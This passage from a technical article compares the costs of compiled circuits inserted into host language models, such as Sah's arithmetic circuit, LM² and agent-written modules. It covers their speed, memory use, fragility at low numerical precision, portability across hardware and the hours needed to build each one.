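Even so, the 16-bit sparse version takes 36% longer than the unmodified host to process the prompt in Granite and 49% longer in Qwen, although the circuit's non-zero weights amount to under 0.06% of the host's. Part of the delay comes from the overhead of starting many small operations from Python, which Sah expects custom GPU code to reduce.

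For now, the low-memory sparse version also needs special software. The dense version can load in the standard software, but its layers must be padded to equal size, which increases memory to 19.19 GiB for Granite and 24.65 GiB for Qwen, about three times what the original models use.

Sah also shrank Granite and its circuit to 4.60 GiB by compressing the host's weights to 4 bits, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the set of science questions, fell from 75.5% to 65.0%. With 8-bit weights, accuracy was 75.0% and the size was 6.07 GiB. The savings come from compressing the host, which also works without a circuit.

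LM² has a more extreme trade-off. With Qwen3.5-0.8B as host, the complete model takes up 18.1 GB, down from 22 GB in an earlier version, while the host alone would need under 2 GB at 16 bits per weight. The story generator has 5.7 million non-zero weights, all small integers, and would fit in a separate file of a few megabytes.

In return, LM² can skip Qwen's own layers while writing a story, and it then produces 85 to 90 characters per second on an Nvidia L4, using one host token per character. At the same host-token rate, QwenPU would take nearly five minutes to produce one character.

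The generator in LM² is also worse at predicting stories than the model that QwenPU runs. It needs 1.145 bits per character on new text, compared with 0.894, which means it typically gives the right next character a probability of about 45% rather than about 54%. The constraints that make LM² easy to compile may be partly responsible, but the two generators also differ in other ways.

Here are the main costs side by side, including the time to make each module.

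| System | Running cost | Size | Time to make |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural Comprehension (Weng and colleagues) | 1–3% more time in T5 on two simple tasks | 51.8 million parameters to add columns | 48 hours of an engineer's time for addition |
| Arithmetic circuit, sparse 16-bit (Sah) | 36–49% more time to read a long prompt | 1.1 GiB of extra GPU memory in Granite, 2.7 GiB in Qwen | Seconds, once the compiler exists |
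| LM² (Chawla and Dhiman) | 1 host token per character (QwenPU: about 25,000) | 18.1 GB in total | 73 minutes to train the generator |
| Agent-written circuits (Rivadeneira Quintero) | Host must run in 32-bit precision | 52–82 million added entries for addition in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Median of 2.2 hours for addition, 4.5 hours for later tasks |

### Low precision and different hardware

Compiled circuits can be more fragile than trained networks when the number format changes. Sah's circuit keeps a gate shut with a weight of about −2 million. Of the two common 16-bit formats, bfloat16 can represent numbers that large, but FP16 can't go beyond ±65,504, so in FP16 the weight becomes minus infinity. SiLU then multiplies infinity by zero, which produces an error value. Limiting these weights to ±4,096 fixes the problem.

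Compressing the circuit itself to 8 or 4 bits fails for another reason. Its division step uses a series of neurons whose scales range from very small to very large, and the compression rounds the small ones to zero. In Sah's test, the error was 37.4 with 8 bits and 81.0 with 4 bits. The 4-bit result is useless because column totals in a multiplication only go up to 81. The safe option is to compress only the host and keep the circuit in 32-bit precision. This also corrected all five multiplications that Granite had got wrong because of 16-bit rounding.

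Some compilers have a "fast math" option that allows small numerical shortcuts. When this option is on, the circuit no longer outputs exactly zero on ordinary text.

With supported settings, Sah's circuits transfer well between machines. On 600 new problems, Qwen's circuit calculated every answer correctly on both an Apple computer and an Nvidia A100. Granite's circuit answered all 600 correctly on the Apple computer and 598 on the A100.

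Rivadeneira Quintero's modules have a worse record, as their multiplication failures on a laptop showed. They need 32 bits per weight, which takes twice the memory of the usual 16, and some of their groups calculate in 64 bits. Even the 64-bit steps can give a slightly different last digit on some processors when the text is longer than 2,048 tokens. Rivadeneira Quintero makes claims only for the type of hardware tested.

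An external calculator avoids most of these problems because it receives the digits as text and does the arithmetic outside the host model. Changing the host's precision can still affect whether the host sends the calculator the right calculation.

### Hours of work per circuit

An engineer spent 48 hours on Weng and colleagues' addition module, while Rivadeneira Quintero's agent wrote addition circuits in 1.0 to 7.2 hours, measured from its first use of the host to its last. Successful sessions for multiplication and the reasoning tasks took 1.7 to 10.2 hours.

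These figures leave out the failed sessions and the development sessions behind the agent's manual. The manual didn't save much effort. In five of eight comparisons, official sessions needed fewer model runs than the development sessions to reach a circuit that was perfect on the practice problems, and in two they needed more.

Sah's automatic compiler is much faster, taking 2.7 seconds to compile six-digit arithmetic into Granite and 6.4 seconds for Qwen. On a test that included some formats known to cause trouble, accuracy was 94.3% in Granite and 97.0% in Qwen. But someone had to design the compiler first, and a host with a different architecture can require new design work, as Gemma 4 did. A calculator doesn't need a new circuit for each host, though the host must be able to send it the right calculation.
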